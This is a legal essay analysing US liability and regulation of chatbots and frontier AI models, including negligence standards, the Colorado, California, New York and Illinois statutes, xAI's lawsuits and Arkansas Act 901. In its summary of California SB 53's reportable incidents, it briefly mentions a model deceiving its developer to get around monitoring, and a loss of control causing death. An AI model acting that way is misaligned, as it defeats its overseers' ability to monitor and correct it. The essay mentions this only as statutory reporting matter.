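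The DVD program in *Corley* unlocked a disc whether or not anyone read its code, but a chatbot's main function is to produce language. A reply that encourages self-harm can cause harm only if a person reads and understands it, so the state cannot describe the danger without describing the message. Defenders of output duties can draw a much better comparison with *Corley* for an AI agent that moves money, deletes files or attacks a computer network, since those results do not depend on persuading anyone.

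Recent plaintiffs have mostly avoided the problem by suing over a product's features rather than its words. In *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, a California judge held that Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, covers decisions about publishing but not decisions about design. Her examples of design, in Hilbert's summary, were beauty filters, features that maximise engagement, and failures to verify age. A jury later awarded compensatory and punitive damages against Meta and Google. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the judge let a rejected job applicant argue that the vendor of screening software had acted as the employers' agent, so the case was about hiring decisions rather than the software's words.

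Hilbert reads these cases, along with *Garcia* and *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), as making companies responsible for what their systems do, though on different grounds. *Anderson* fits least well. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations because they were TikTok's own expression. That reasoning gives companies a basis for a First Amendment defence.

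Thayer thinks three recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened that defence. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court reasoned that a state's powers include the ordinary and appropriate means of using them. Thayer concludes that a state may restrict the digital version of anything it may restrict in a shop. In *Moody*, the majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and he thinks chatbots, which mainly respond to prompts, resemble those feeds. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app, because Congress would have passed the law over data-collection concerns alone. Thayer infers that a law whose main purpose is unrelated to content may escape First Amendment review.

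Thayer reads these decisions too broadly. The Texas law in *Paxton* covered sexual material that a state could already keep from minors. In *Moody*, the Court left open the question about behaviour-driven feeds. In *TikTok*, it assumed that the First Amendment applied, then upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. The decisions do support regulating access, and his proposals go no further than that. He would require chatbot users to open accounts and prove their age, link children's accounts to a parent's, and make companies publish figures on risks to minors.

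For the account rule, Thayer relies on the doctrine of attractive nuisance, under which a landowner whose swimming pool tempts children must fence it. That analogy supports limits on who can use a chatbot, but not on what it says. Thayer advises legislators to avoid content-based restrictions, so an advocate of output duties can use his reading of the cases but not his conclusion.

### Why negligence law can live with "reasonable care"

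Even if a court held that outputs are a product, the duty would still have to be clear enough to obey. Supporters can point out that American courts have applied "reasonable care" since the nineteenth century without striking it down as vague.

A negligence plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed her a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and injured her as a result. Suppose a man dies after a chatbot tells him that two medicines are safe together, and his family sues. The jury sees the conversation, the developer's test results and any earlier complaints about medical answers. Experts explain what other developers do and what a better filter would have cost. The jurors then decide whether a reasonably careful developer would have done more.

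Judge Learned Hand expressed this comparison as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. Suppose a filter costs $1 million a year and would remove a yearly 2% chance of a $10 million loss. P × L is then $200,000, so leaving the filter out is not careless. If the chance is 20%, P × L is $2 million and leaving it out is careless. Juries rarely have such exact figures, but they weigh the same three factors.

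Custom in the trade is strong evidence of reasonable care, though a jury need not accept it as the standard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tug company lost barges in a storm after its tugs, which had no working radios, missed the weather warnings. Although few other owners supplied radios, Judge Learned Hand held the company liable, since a whole trade may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

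These procedures make up for the looseness of the phrase. The jury judges one past event and does not have to define carelessness in general. The defendant pays only if someone was injured, and usually only for the loss. A judge can take the case from the jury if the evidence is too weak. Courts readily compensate broken bones and deaths, but they have always been wary of negligence claims for distress alone. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), Justice Holmes rejected a vagueness challenge to a criminal antitrust law, observing that a man's fate often depends on correctly estimating how a jury will later judge some matter of degree.

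A regulatory statute can use the phrase "reasonable care" without most of the context that negligence law gives it. If an attorney general can sue over a risk, there may be no injured person and no single conversation to examine. Penalties may multiply by the number of users. The trade may have no settled custom, as with developers who release new models every few weeks. Outsiders also cannot easily see why a model replied as it did, a problem Hilbert counts among the gaps in existing law. A legislature can also attach the duty to harms that negligence law never covered, as Arkansas's Act 901 does with its test of what a platform "should have known" about its design. In the invented clause, "harm" is less clear than "reasonable care".

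### Colorado's statute and xAI's lawsuit

Colorado tried this approach in *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). The statute covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about a person's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. A developer of such a system had to use "reasonable care" to protect Colorado residents from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. The definition excluded the use of a system only to find and correct bias, or only to widen a pool of applicants to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

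Only the attorney general could enforce the duty. Each violation was an unfair trade practice with a penalty of $20,000. The attorney general could also write rules. A developer that followed the statute and the rules gained a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning the state would have to prove otherwise.

This was a fairly easy test for the product view because the duty concerned decisions about jobs and loans more than conversation, and the word "unlawful" tied it to discrimination law that courts already knew. Most chatbots were exempt if they played no substantial part in such decisions and their use policy prohibited "discriminatory or harmful" content. That exemption depended on the undefined word "harmful", as a bare duty to prevent harmful outputs would, but here the word protected developers from liability instead of exposing them to it.

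On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado attorney general Philip Weiser. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) alleged that Grok was a high-risk system because businesses relied on it for the kinds of decisions the law lists. Its main First Amendment claim was compelled speech. xAI argued that Colorado, by disfavouring some unequal treatment while exempting efforts to increase diversity, was forcing it to alter Grok's answers to fit the state's view of a contested subject. The company relied on *Hurley*, the Boston parade case, and on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples.

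xAI's vagueness claim consisted mostly of questions about the law's terms. If the law protects "perceived" traits, who has to perceive them? How far back does "historical discrimination" go, and does it include the nineteenth-century treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants? When is an AI system a "substantial factor" in a decision, if the term includes any use of the system to generate any content on which someone bases the decision? How many consumer complaints make a "credible report"? The company added that the official who would answer these questions by rule was also the only one who could sue to enforce the law.

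The objection to "reasonable care" is weak. It asserts in two sentences that the phrase is undefined and uncertain, which an ordinary negligence defendant could also say. The objection to "historical discrimination" is much stronger, because no court has a settled test for it and a company's liability could depend on the answer. xAI's position was also awkward because its own consumer terms of service forbid "illegal, harmful, or abusive activities". The terms name some specific uses, such as automated decisions about credit or jobs, but they also rely on general words, including a ban on uses that harm people. A contract may use looser words than a penal law, but the terms do suggest that people in the industry can work with a general standard.

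The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, after a December 2025 executive order had accused Colorado's law of embedding "ideological bias" in AI models. According to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the department argued only that the law violated equal protection, not that it was unclear. It said that liability for unequal results would push developers to discriminate to even them out, and that the diversity exemption permitted deliberate discrimination.

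Colorado did not defend the statute for long. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations, partly because it regulated results regardless of intent, and Weiser had called it "really problematic". The parties jointly asked the court to suspend the case, and a magistrate judge agreed on 27 April. The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, bars Weiser from starting any enforcement, including an investigation, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. It also covers any law that replaced the statute in the same legislative session. xAI does not have to file its request until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules.

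The parties therefore agreed to the halt, and the judge did not rule on whether any part of the statute was vague. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the joint motion raised the possibility that lawmakers would replace or amend the statute before it took effect on 30 June.

Lawmakers did so within weeks. Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the earlier one "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, 2026). The new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It also leaves out the bias audits and the diversity provision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026).

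The Colorado General Assembly replaced the standard of care with a list of tasks. A developer must tell the businesses that use its system about the system's purpose, known harmful uses, categories of training data and known limits, and must keep records for three years. A business that turns someone down with the system's help must explain the decision in plain language within 30 days, and must offer a way to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, a human review. The chatbot exemption now applies if nobody markets or configures the chatbot for important decisions and its use policy forbids that use, so a company can check whether it qualifies by reading its own contracts and advertisements. Some vague terms remain, such as notice of changes "within a reasonable time", but they apply to paperwork.

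*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the attorney general had scheduled a hearing on rules under the new law for 26 October 2026. By 16 November, the Clearinghouse's docket still listed no injunction request and no ruling on vagueness. The terms that xAI attacked most effectively are gone, so a court may never decide whether they were too vague. The episode is evidence that the standard had little political support once a well-funded company challenged it, not that it was constitutionally weak.

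### If outputs are speech

An appeals court could still hold that a chatbot's replies are speech, and the short clause would then be very hard to defend. Calling the duty a safety standard would not help, because the state would be trying to make the content of the replies safer. Having juries decide the issue instead of regulators would not avoid the First Amendment either, because the Supreme Court has treated damages for speech as a government restriction on that speech since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964).

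*Snyder v. Phelps* (2011) shows how the First Amendment limits loose jury standards. A church had picketed near a soldier's funeral with signs condemning homosexuality, and a jury found its conduct "outrageous" and awarded the soldier's father millions of dollars. The Court held that the First Amendment barred the award, partly because jurors could use such a flexible word to punish opinions they disliked. Jurors could use "unreasonable" the same way against a chatbot's answer about abortion or immigration. But the ruling also depended on the signs addressing matters of public concern. Private chatbot messages encouraging a particular user to hurt himself have a much weaker claim to that protection, so a wrongful-death suit like Garcia's could survive a First Amendment challenge that would defeat a general duty of care.

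Claims about features would also survive more easily. A state could still require age checks or forbid a companion app to send messages that draw users back, and courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to such rules. But these rules address the worst cases only indirectly. Hilbert, who makes the strongest case for liability, concedes that when a chatbot's words to a suicidal child are themselves the harm, the law has no clear basis for separating product from speech.

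A clause can still use "reasonable care" to set how hard a developer must try, provided that other words in the clause define what the developer must try to prevent. The defamation clause above, for example, requires "reasonable measures" against one identified false statement. This use makes a duty easier to defend, because a developer that tested its system and fixed known faults would not be liable for a reply that still got through.

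## The view that law should govern safety procedures and leave outputs alone

A legislature can require a developer to write, publish and follow a safety plan, test its models and report serious incidents, without defining which outputs the developer must prevent. Colorado moved in this direction in 2026 when it replaced its duty of reasonable care with requirements to give notices and keep records. California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes of this kind for the most powerful models.

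The main attraction of procedural duties is that a court can tell whether a company has broken one without deciding whether any reply was harmful. The court only has to check, for example, whether the company posted its safety plan on its website and filed incident reports on time. Officials also gain little power over what a model says. An attorney general who dislikes a chatbot's answers about a senator cannot fine the developer for them, because no answer violates the statute. For the same reason, the statute gives developers no incentive to refuse lawful questions.

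The approach was also easier to enact. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that aimed to prevent catastrophic harms from the largest models, and then convened a group of experts to suggest an alternative. A California Legislature analysis describes the result, SB 53, as "a very light-touch approach" centred on transparency.

### What SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 require

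SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company can calculate both figures from its own records.

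A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include how it sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which the statute ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. They also include the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside testers, and its protection of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

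Each new model also needs a transparency report. Every frontier developer must state the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a regular summary of the risks from using its models inside the company.

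Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that causes a death. They also include cases outside testing where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

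A large developer violates SB 53 if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a required document;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about its catastrophic risks or its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith;
- fails to report an incident;
- fails to follow its own framework.

Only the attorney general can sue. Smaller frontier developers must publish and report, but the penalty clause does not mention them, so they face no fine under it.

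New York and Illinois adopted the same core template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. New York's first version of the RAISE Act was harsher, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, lawmakers cut both figures by nine-tenths in 2026. The main differences that remain are these:

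| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Main addition | None | Registration, and an office that can add reporting rules | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |

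The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts. The filing has nothing to do with what the model says, and the act contains no procedure for refusing one, which weakens any argument that the requirement is a licence to speak.

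Illinois went furthest in checking whether developers do what they have promised. Under the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer's auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or be paid a fee that depends on the findings. The auditor reads unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied". The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

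These statutes still contain vague terms, such as "material modification" and "as appropriate", and New York's office will have to decide how much detail is enough. But the duty a company is most likely to breach is the duty to follow its own framework, which depends on text the company wrote. The company would struggle to argue that it lacked fair notice of that text, and it can rewrite any part that is unclear.

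### Compelled disclosure and xAI v. Bonta

The First Amendment still applies to statutes that leave outputs alone, because a duty to publish compels a company to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the three tests that courts use. Strict scrutiny is the default when government dictates what a speaker must say. Courts apply two milder tests to commercial speech, which covers advertising and other speech closely tied to a sale. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Under *Zauderer* (1985), the most lenient test and one that most disclosure laws survive, the state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

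The first major test for AI concerns another California statute, AB 2013. It requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it. The summary must address twelve topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, days before the law took effect. It argued that the law compelled it to speak, discriminated against its viewpoint, destroyed the value of its trade secrets and used vague terms.

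In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to issue a preliminary injunction against California's AI training disclosure law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces much of his reasoning. He found that the law probably regulated commercial speech, because the summaries it requires would help people choose between competing models. For instance, a user with a medical question might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data.

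xAI replied that the law's real purpose was to root out bias in training data and so to influence Grok's opinions. Bernal noted that the passage about bias that xAI quoted came from a labour federation that supported the bill. It did not come from a legislator or the statute, and nothing in the text told a developer to change its data or its model's answers. This is the best judicial support so far for the claim that disclosure laws keep officials away from outputs.

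Bernal was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial. He still applied *Central Hudson*, which is harder for the state to satisfy than *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", though not a likelihood. Evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers, or that California had required more than it needed to.

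On vagueness, Bernal conceded that "high-level summary" was "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but a precise list of topics followed it. xAI objected that the list was not exhaustive, so developers could not know what else to include. Bernal answered that a law with no list at all can be clear enough. xAI also objected that "dataset" was undefined, though it had used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

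He left open whether "training" data and "development" data mean the same thing, since that question needed evidence about legislative intent and industry usage. He also declined to decide how the law treats systems that one developer licenses from another, because xAI had brought an as-applied challenge and had not alleged that it had any such systems. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The ruling shows that a list can clarify a loose phrase, but it does not settle whether AB 2013 is clear, since a better-prepared challenger could do better.

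xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California answered that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", in the words that MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes. Not every free-speech group took the company's side. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* announced a brief supporting the state on the First Amendment claim, on the ground that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. The judges heard argument on 18 November 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision as of 28 November.

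Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could reach beyond training data and undermine SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, while a ruling based only on vagueness or trade secrets would threaten them less. A spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the state, called the company's chances "probably pretty low". A Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, though judges there would read it.

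### Disclosing facts and judging lawful speech

The same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had already blocked one reporting duty in August 2024, when it held in *NetChoice v. Bonta* that the duty probably violated the First Amendment on its face. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required online businesses to write a "Data Protection Impact Assessment" before offering a service that children were likely to use. The business had to assess, among other things, whether the service could expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content, and plan how to reduce the risk.

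The court reasoned that, to estimate a child's chance of seeing harmful material, a business completing the report would first have to decide which material was harmful, and most of that material was other people's lawful speech. According to the extracts in Eric Goldman's blog post *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024), the court concluded that the requirement "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State". It applied strict scrutiny because the opinions businesses had to give in the report had no connection with any sale. The judges rejected California's argument that the reports fell outside the First Amendment because they would stay confidential.

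A duty to write a report can therefore work as a duty about content. California had not banned any post or video, or even required the businesses to publish their conclusions. The challenge also succeeded against the requirement as written, because every business the act covered had to make the same kind of judgement. The same three judges noted in their 2026 decision that the requirement remained blocked.

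A second 2024 decision, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, supports the same conclusion. It concerned a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate posts, using categories set by the state. Sokhansanj and Arnold write that the Ninth Circuit suggested a state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies. California had gone further by making them take positions on hate speech, racism, misinformation and radicalisation.

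Comparing these cases with AB 2013 suggests a line between reporting facts about a product and giving opinions on lawful speech. The date a developer collected its data and the text of a policy it already uses are facts. Whether a video is harmful to a twelve-year-old is an opinion, and the state cannot easily compel a company to give one. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts tied to the product and its users, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue.

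The line is useful but not firm. The Ninth Circuit upheld a city's warning about carrying mobile phones close to the body even though scientists disagreed about the danger, but courts have struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because of scientific disagreement. A statement about a product can be too controversial for *Zauderer* even when it involves no one's speech. King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261* (2026) describes a November 2025 order that paused a law on reporting climate-related financial risk but let a law on corporate climate data proceed during the appeal. The order fits the distinction between judgements and facts, but it is weak evidence because it is temporary.

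SB 53 requires developers to disclose release dates, languages and intended uses, which are plainly facts, and a framework that mostly describes policies the company has chosen. The required summaries of catastrophic risk are more open to legal challenge, because a developer must judge how dangerous its own model is, and experts disagree about that too. A challenger would compare the summaries to the cancer warnings and the blocked impact reports.

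California would have good answers. The developer assesses its own product rather than strangers' posts, and the risks concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, not upsetting ideas. The developer also picks its own method, so the state does not supply the opinion. Illinois takes a larger risk because it requires a company to post an auditor's criticisms on the company's own website. Sokhansanj and Arnold think judges may be warier of disclosures that undercut a company's own message.

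The duty to follow the framework is easier to defend. An attorney general who sues over a skipped test is holding the company to a public promise about its conduct, much as consumer law does when a firm misdescribes its service. The duty would be harder to defend if officials began to review the content of frameworks and press for stricter filters. New York's power to add reporting rules does not go that far, but it gives New York's office more influence than California's agency has.

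### A company can follow its plan and still release a harmful model

Because the developer writes the standard, it can write a weak one. Suppose a company's framework promises extra safeguards once a model can guide a beginner through every stage of making a pathogen. Its next model can guide a beginner through all but one stage, and the company releases it without the safeguards. If someone who already knows the missing stage uses the model to make a weapon, the company would have to report the incident, but the release itself would not violate SB 53 because the company followed its framework.

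The penalties may even encourage modest plans, since each promise a company makes is one it can be fined for breaking. A company can also lower a threshold if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Under the Illinois bill, an auditor will check for compliance and assess the company's internal controls, but need not give an opinion on whether the model is safe to release. California's legislators acknowledged this limit in SB 53's opening findings, which state that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

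Supporters reply that publication exposes a weak plan to journalists, customers, rival firms and legislators, who may then act. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief in support of AB 2013, told Transformer that transparency is "the floor for AI governance, not the ceiling". The three statutes fit this view, because each preserves duties and remedies under other laws. A family could still sue for negligence, the kind of claim that defenders of reasonable care prefer, and the company's published thresholds and test results would help to show what it knew and which precautions it had considered.

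The greater gap is in what the statutes cover. Sewell Setzer's death, after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, would not count as a catastrophic risk, and the maker of a companion app may fall below the computing and revenue thresholds. A legislature could apply the same method to companion chatbots with a clause like this invented one:

> The developer of a companion chatbot shall publish the rules it has given the chatbot for conversations about suicide, the tests it has run on such conversations, and the results. It shall keep those rules and tests in use until it publishes a change.

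This clause mainly requires facts and leaves the company to decide what a good reply is. A court would probably uphold it much more readily than the impact reports. But a company with no rules and no tests could comply by posting a page that said so. If the legislature added a duty to "test for harmful replies and reduce them", the company would again have to decide which lawful replies were harmful, as in the 2024 case. A drafter could prevent that by listing the replies to test for, but this approach was meant to avoid such lists.

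## Can a duty be defined by the harm a user suffers?

Instead of listing forbidden replies, a legislature can name an injury, such as suicide, and forbid whatever causes it. Suicide is clearly a harm, the company chooses its own precautions, and the law does not go out of date when the technology changes. Naming the injury also seems to avoid the vagueness of a word like "harmful", since "suicide" needs no definition.

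Arkansas, California and Texas have passed laws that depend at least partly on harm to users, and federal courts have blocked the relevant parts of each. The laws concern social media and other online services, so only some of the reasoning applies to chatbots.

### Arkansas Act 901

Section 1502, the main provision of Arkansas's Act 901 of 2025, barred a social media platform from using any design, algorithm or feature that "causes" a user to buy a controlled substance, develop an eating disorder, commit or attempt suicide, or develop or sustain an addiction to the platform. The ban applied only if the platform knew or "should have known through the exercise of reasonable care" that the design, algorithm or feature would do so. The attorney general could sue over any violation, and prosecutors could charge knowing and willful violations as misdemeanours.

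NetChoice sued, and on 15 December 2025 Chief Judge Timothy Brooks of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas granted a preliminary injunction in *NetChoice v. Griffin*. He accepted that social media can do real damage, citing Meta's finding that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. But he thought the scale of the harm was largely irrelevant, because under *United States v. Stevens* the government may not decide which speech to protect by weighing its benefits against its harms.

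Brooks found section 1502 probably void for vagueness, applying the stricter test because the act carried criminal penalties and affected speech. The four harms were clear enough, but the section "fails to specify a standard of conduct to which platforms can conform". A platform may know what an eating disorder is and still not know which videos, shown in which order, will lead to one. Liability depended on how sensitive some unidentified user was, and on what a judge or jury later decided the platform should have known about that sensitivity.

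He compared the section to the ban on "annoying" conduct in *Coates*. He also cited *Winters v. New York* (1948), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law against publications that a jury might think incited people in general to violent crime.

Arkansas answered that the act's knowledge requirement gave platforms fair warning. Brooks replied that "should have known" is a negligence standard, which requires no actual knowledge. He reasoned that such a standard does little to reduce the danger of a vague law in speech cases, because speakers will keep well away from anything a jury might later call unreasonable.

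The words "a user" add to the difficulty. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot for a strict diet, and the developer's research suggests that the plans will trigger an eating disorder in ten of them. Under a clause worded like section 1502, it is unclear whether ten is too many. Read literally, one is too many, so the developer must stop giving diet plans to the other 999,990 people as well. Better research would not help, because the developer already knows the figure.

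Brooks raised the same point under the First Amendment. The section limited speech to everyone to protect those who might react badly to it, however few they were. It was also broader than it looked, since controlled substances in Arkansas include the prescription painkiller tramadol.

### The noose search and its chatbot equivalent

Arkansas argued that section 1502 was not content-based, because it dealt with results and never mentioned what a post said. Brooks tested this with the example of someone typing "how to tie a noose" into YouTube's search box. YouTube has chosen to respond with a message of support, links to a suicide crisis line and a warning about the results, followed by an option to "show anyway". Brooks asked whether YouTube could be liable under the act for offering that option.

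He then considered YouTube's homepage, which recommends videos based partly on past searches. Someone who has searched for cat videos will see more cat videos. If YouTube treated the noose search the same way, it should probably know that its recommendations could lead the person who made it to attempt suicide. To avoid liability, YouTube would have to treat the two searches differently because of their subject, replacing its own editorial judgement with the state's. Arkansas had practically conceded the point by writing that a platform could not use "an AI-algorithm pushing certain types of content" if it knew the harm would follow. Brooks concluded that the rules on drugs, eating disorders and suicide were content-based and had to pass strict scrutiny.

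A chatbot that receives the same question might be talking to a theatre's props maker, a novelist, a student reading about lynching or someone in danger. It can explain the knot, refuse, ask why the user wants to know or give the number of a crisis line. If it gives the number first and explains the knot after the user writes that it is for a play, the developer has built its own version of "show anyway", but cannot tell from a clause about systems that "cause" suicide whether that precaution was enough. The homepage problem returns if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations. When the same user asks a month later about ropes for a camping trip, the developer must already have decided whether the earlier question still counts.

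The comparison is less favourable to developers because a search engine may have only five words to go on, while a companion chatbot may have months of messages in which the user has described wanting to die. Those messages show the user's sensitivity, and a jury could fairly ask why the system ignored it.

The other difference is that search results are mostly other people's videos. Brooks stressed that making a platform suppress posts burdens the people who wrote them as well as the platform. A chatbot's reply has no outside author, so only the developer's and the user's interests are at stake. Both differences would help a state defend a rule about what a system must do after a user discloses suicidal thoughts. They would help much less with a rule against causing suicide, which would still apply to the novelist and the props maker.

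### A clear provision that still failed

Section 1503 of Act 901 was much more specific. It applied when a child under 16 committed suicide, or was seriously injured in an attempt, "following exposure to online content promoting, or otherwise advancing, self-harm or suicide". The platform also had to have hosted, promoted or shared the content, or otherwise connected the child with it. The penalty of up to $10,000 per violation applied only to platforms that broke the rule "knowingly and willfully".

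Brooks thought this section was probably not vague, because it described particular content and conduct and did not require a platform to predict how a user would react. Under Arkansas law, a willful violator must know that the act is wrong or risky, or consciously disregard that, so a company could hardly commit a willful violation without realizing it.

The section still probably violated the First Amendment, because it singled out speech by its content and the state could not show that it had chosen the least restrictive means. NetChoice had proposed that Arkansas instead enforce its existing law against encouraging another person's suicide. The state had to prove that this would work less well, but it offered no argument or evidence. The act also did not restrict the same material in other media. Netflix could stream *13 Reasons Why*, a drama that graphically depicts a suicide, while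 YouTube risked liability for showing clips of it. Arkansas replied that other media had not produced the same research and whistleblowers, but its own exhibits linked suicidal thoughts to internet addiction of any kind.

A state defending a similar rule for chatbots could do better on both points if it prepared the evidence. A prosecutor cannot charge a chatbot with encouraging a suicide and would struggle to show that anyone at its developer had encouraged that particular victim, so the existing crime is a weaker alternative to the rule than it is for human speakers. A chatbot also differs from a television drama in a way that affects the risk, because it replies to the user's own messages. Arkansas lost partly because it asserted such a difference without proving it, so the state would need studies or case records showing that this makes chatbots more dangerous than other media.

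The injunction left in place parents' right to sue for damages under section 1503. A federal court can generally block a state law only by ordering the officials who enforce it to stop, and the state's lawyers told Brooks that the attorney general had no power to enforce that part of the section.

Brooks considered addiction, the fourth harm in section 1502, separately. He assumed that this rule was content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny, but the rule failed that test too. The act directed that a platform "shall not use" an algorithm it knows is addictive for some habitual users, even if it wants to offer the algorithm to more moderate ones. But he thought the state could probably restrict infinite scroll and autoplay, because neither expresses much and users could reach the same posts without them. Making people opt in to addictive features would also burden speech less than a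 ban.

The provision that Brooks blocked therefore covered features that a state could probably regulate by name, because it identified them only by their effect. A legislature worried about companion chatbots that keep lonely users talking would do better to name the feature, such as unprompted messages to users who have logged off, than to prohibit any design that causes dependence.

### California's "materially detrimental" and "best interests"

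Another way to save a harm standard is to limit it to serious harm. California tried this in the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which prohibits using a child's data in ways that are "materially detrimental" to health or well-being. The Ninth Circuit kept that rule blocked in March 2026.

California argued that the phrase plainly meant "meaningful harm" to a child's physical state, mental state, or overall health and happiness. This definition replaces "material" with "meaningful" and adds happiness, which is no easier to measure than well-being. The state gave clear examples, such as recommending tobacco, alcohol or gambling to children, but they didn't settle ordinary cases like lost sleep. Because the statute referred to "a child", an official could judge the harm by any single user's reaction. Penalties were up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an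 intentional one.

California's best argument was that the rule applied only to businesses that already knew of the harm. Courts have accepted this reasoning elsewhere. Federal law forbids possessing pseudoephedrine, a cold remedy, with reasonable cause to believe that someone will turn it into illegal drugs. Defendants under that law can judge their situation from the facts because it is already clear what counts as illegal drug-making.

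The California rule was different because it was unclear what counted as harm. A company might know that a feature reduces children's sleep by 20 minutes a night and still not know whether it was breaking the law, since nothing in the act indicated whether 20 minutes was "material", however much the company learned about the children.

The same words also defeated a rule with a carefully defined subject. The act defined "dark patterns" as interfaces designed or manipulated with the substantial effect of impairing users' choices, and one part of the rule barred businesses from using them to lead a child into any action that was materially detrimental to the child. The judges held that knowing what a dark pattern was did not help a business tell which harms counted. A statute that defines "companion chatbot" in detail but leaves "harm to the user" undefined will have the same problem.

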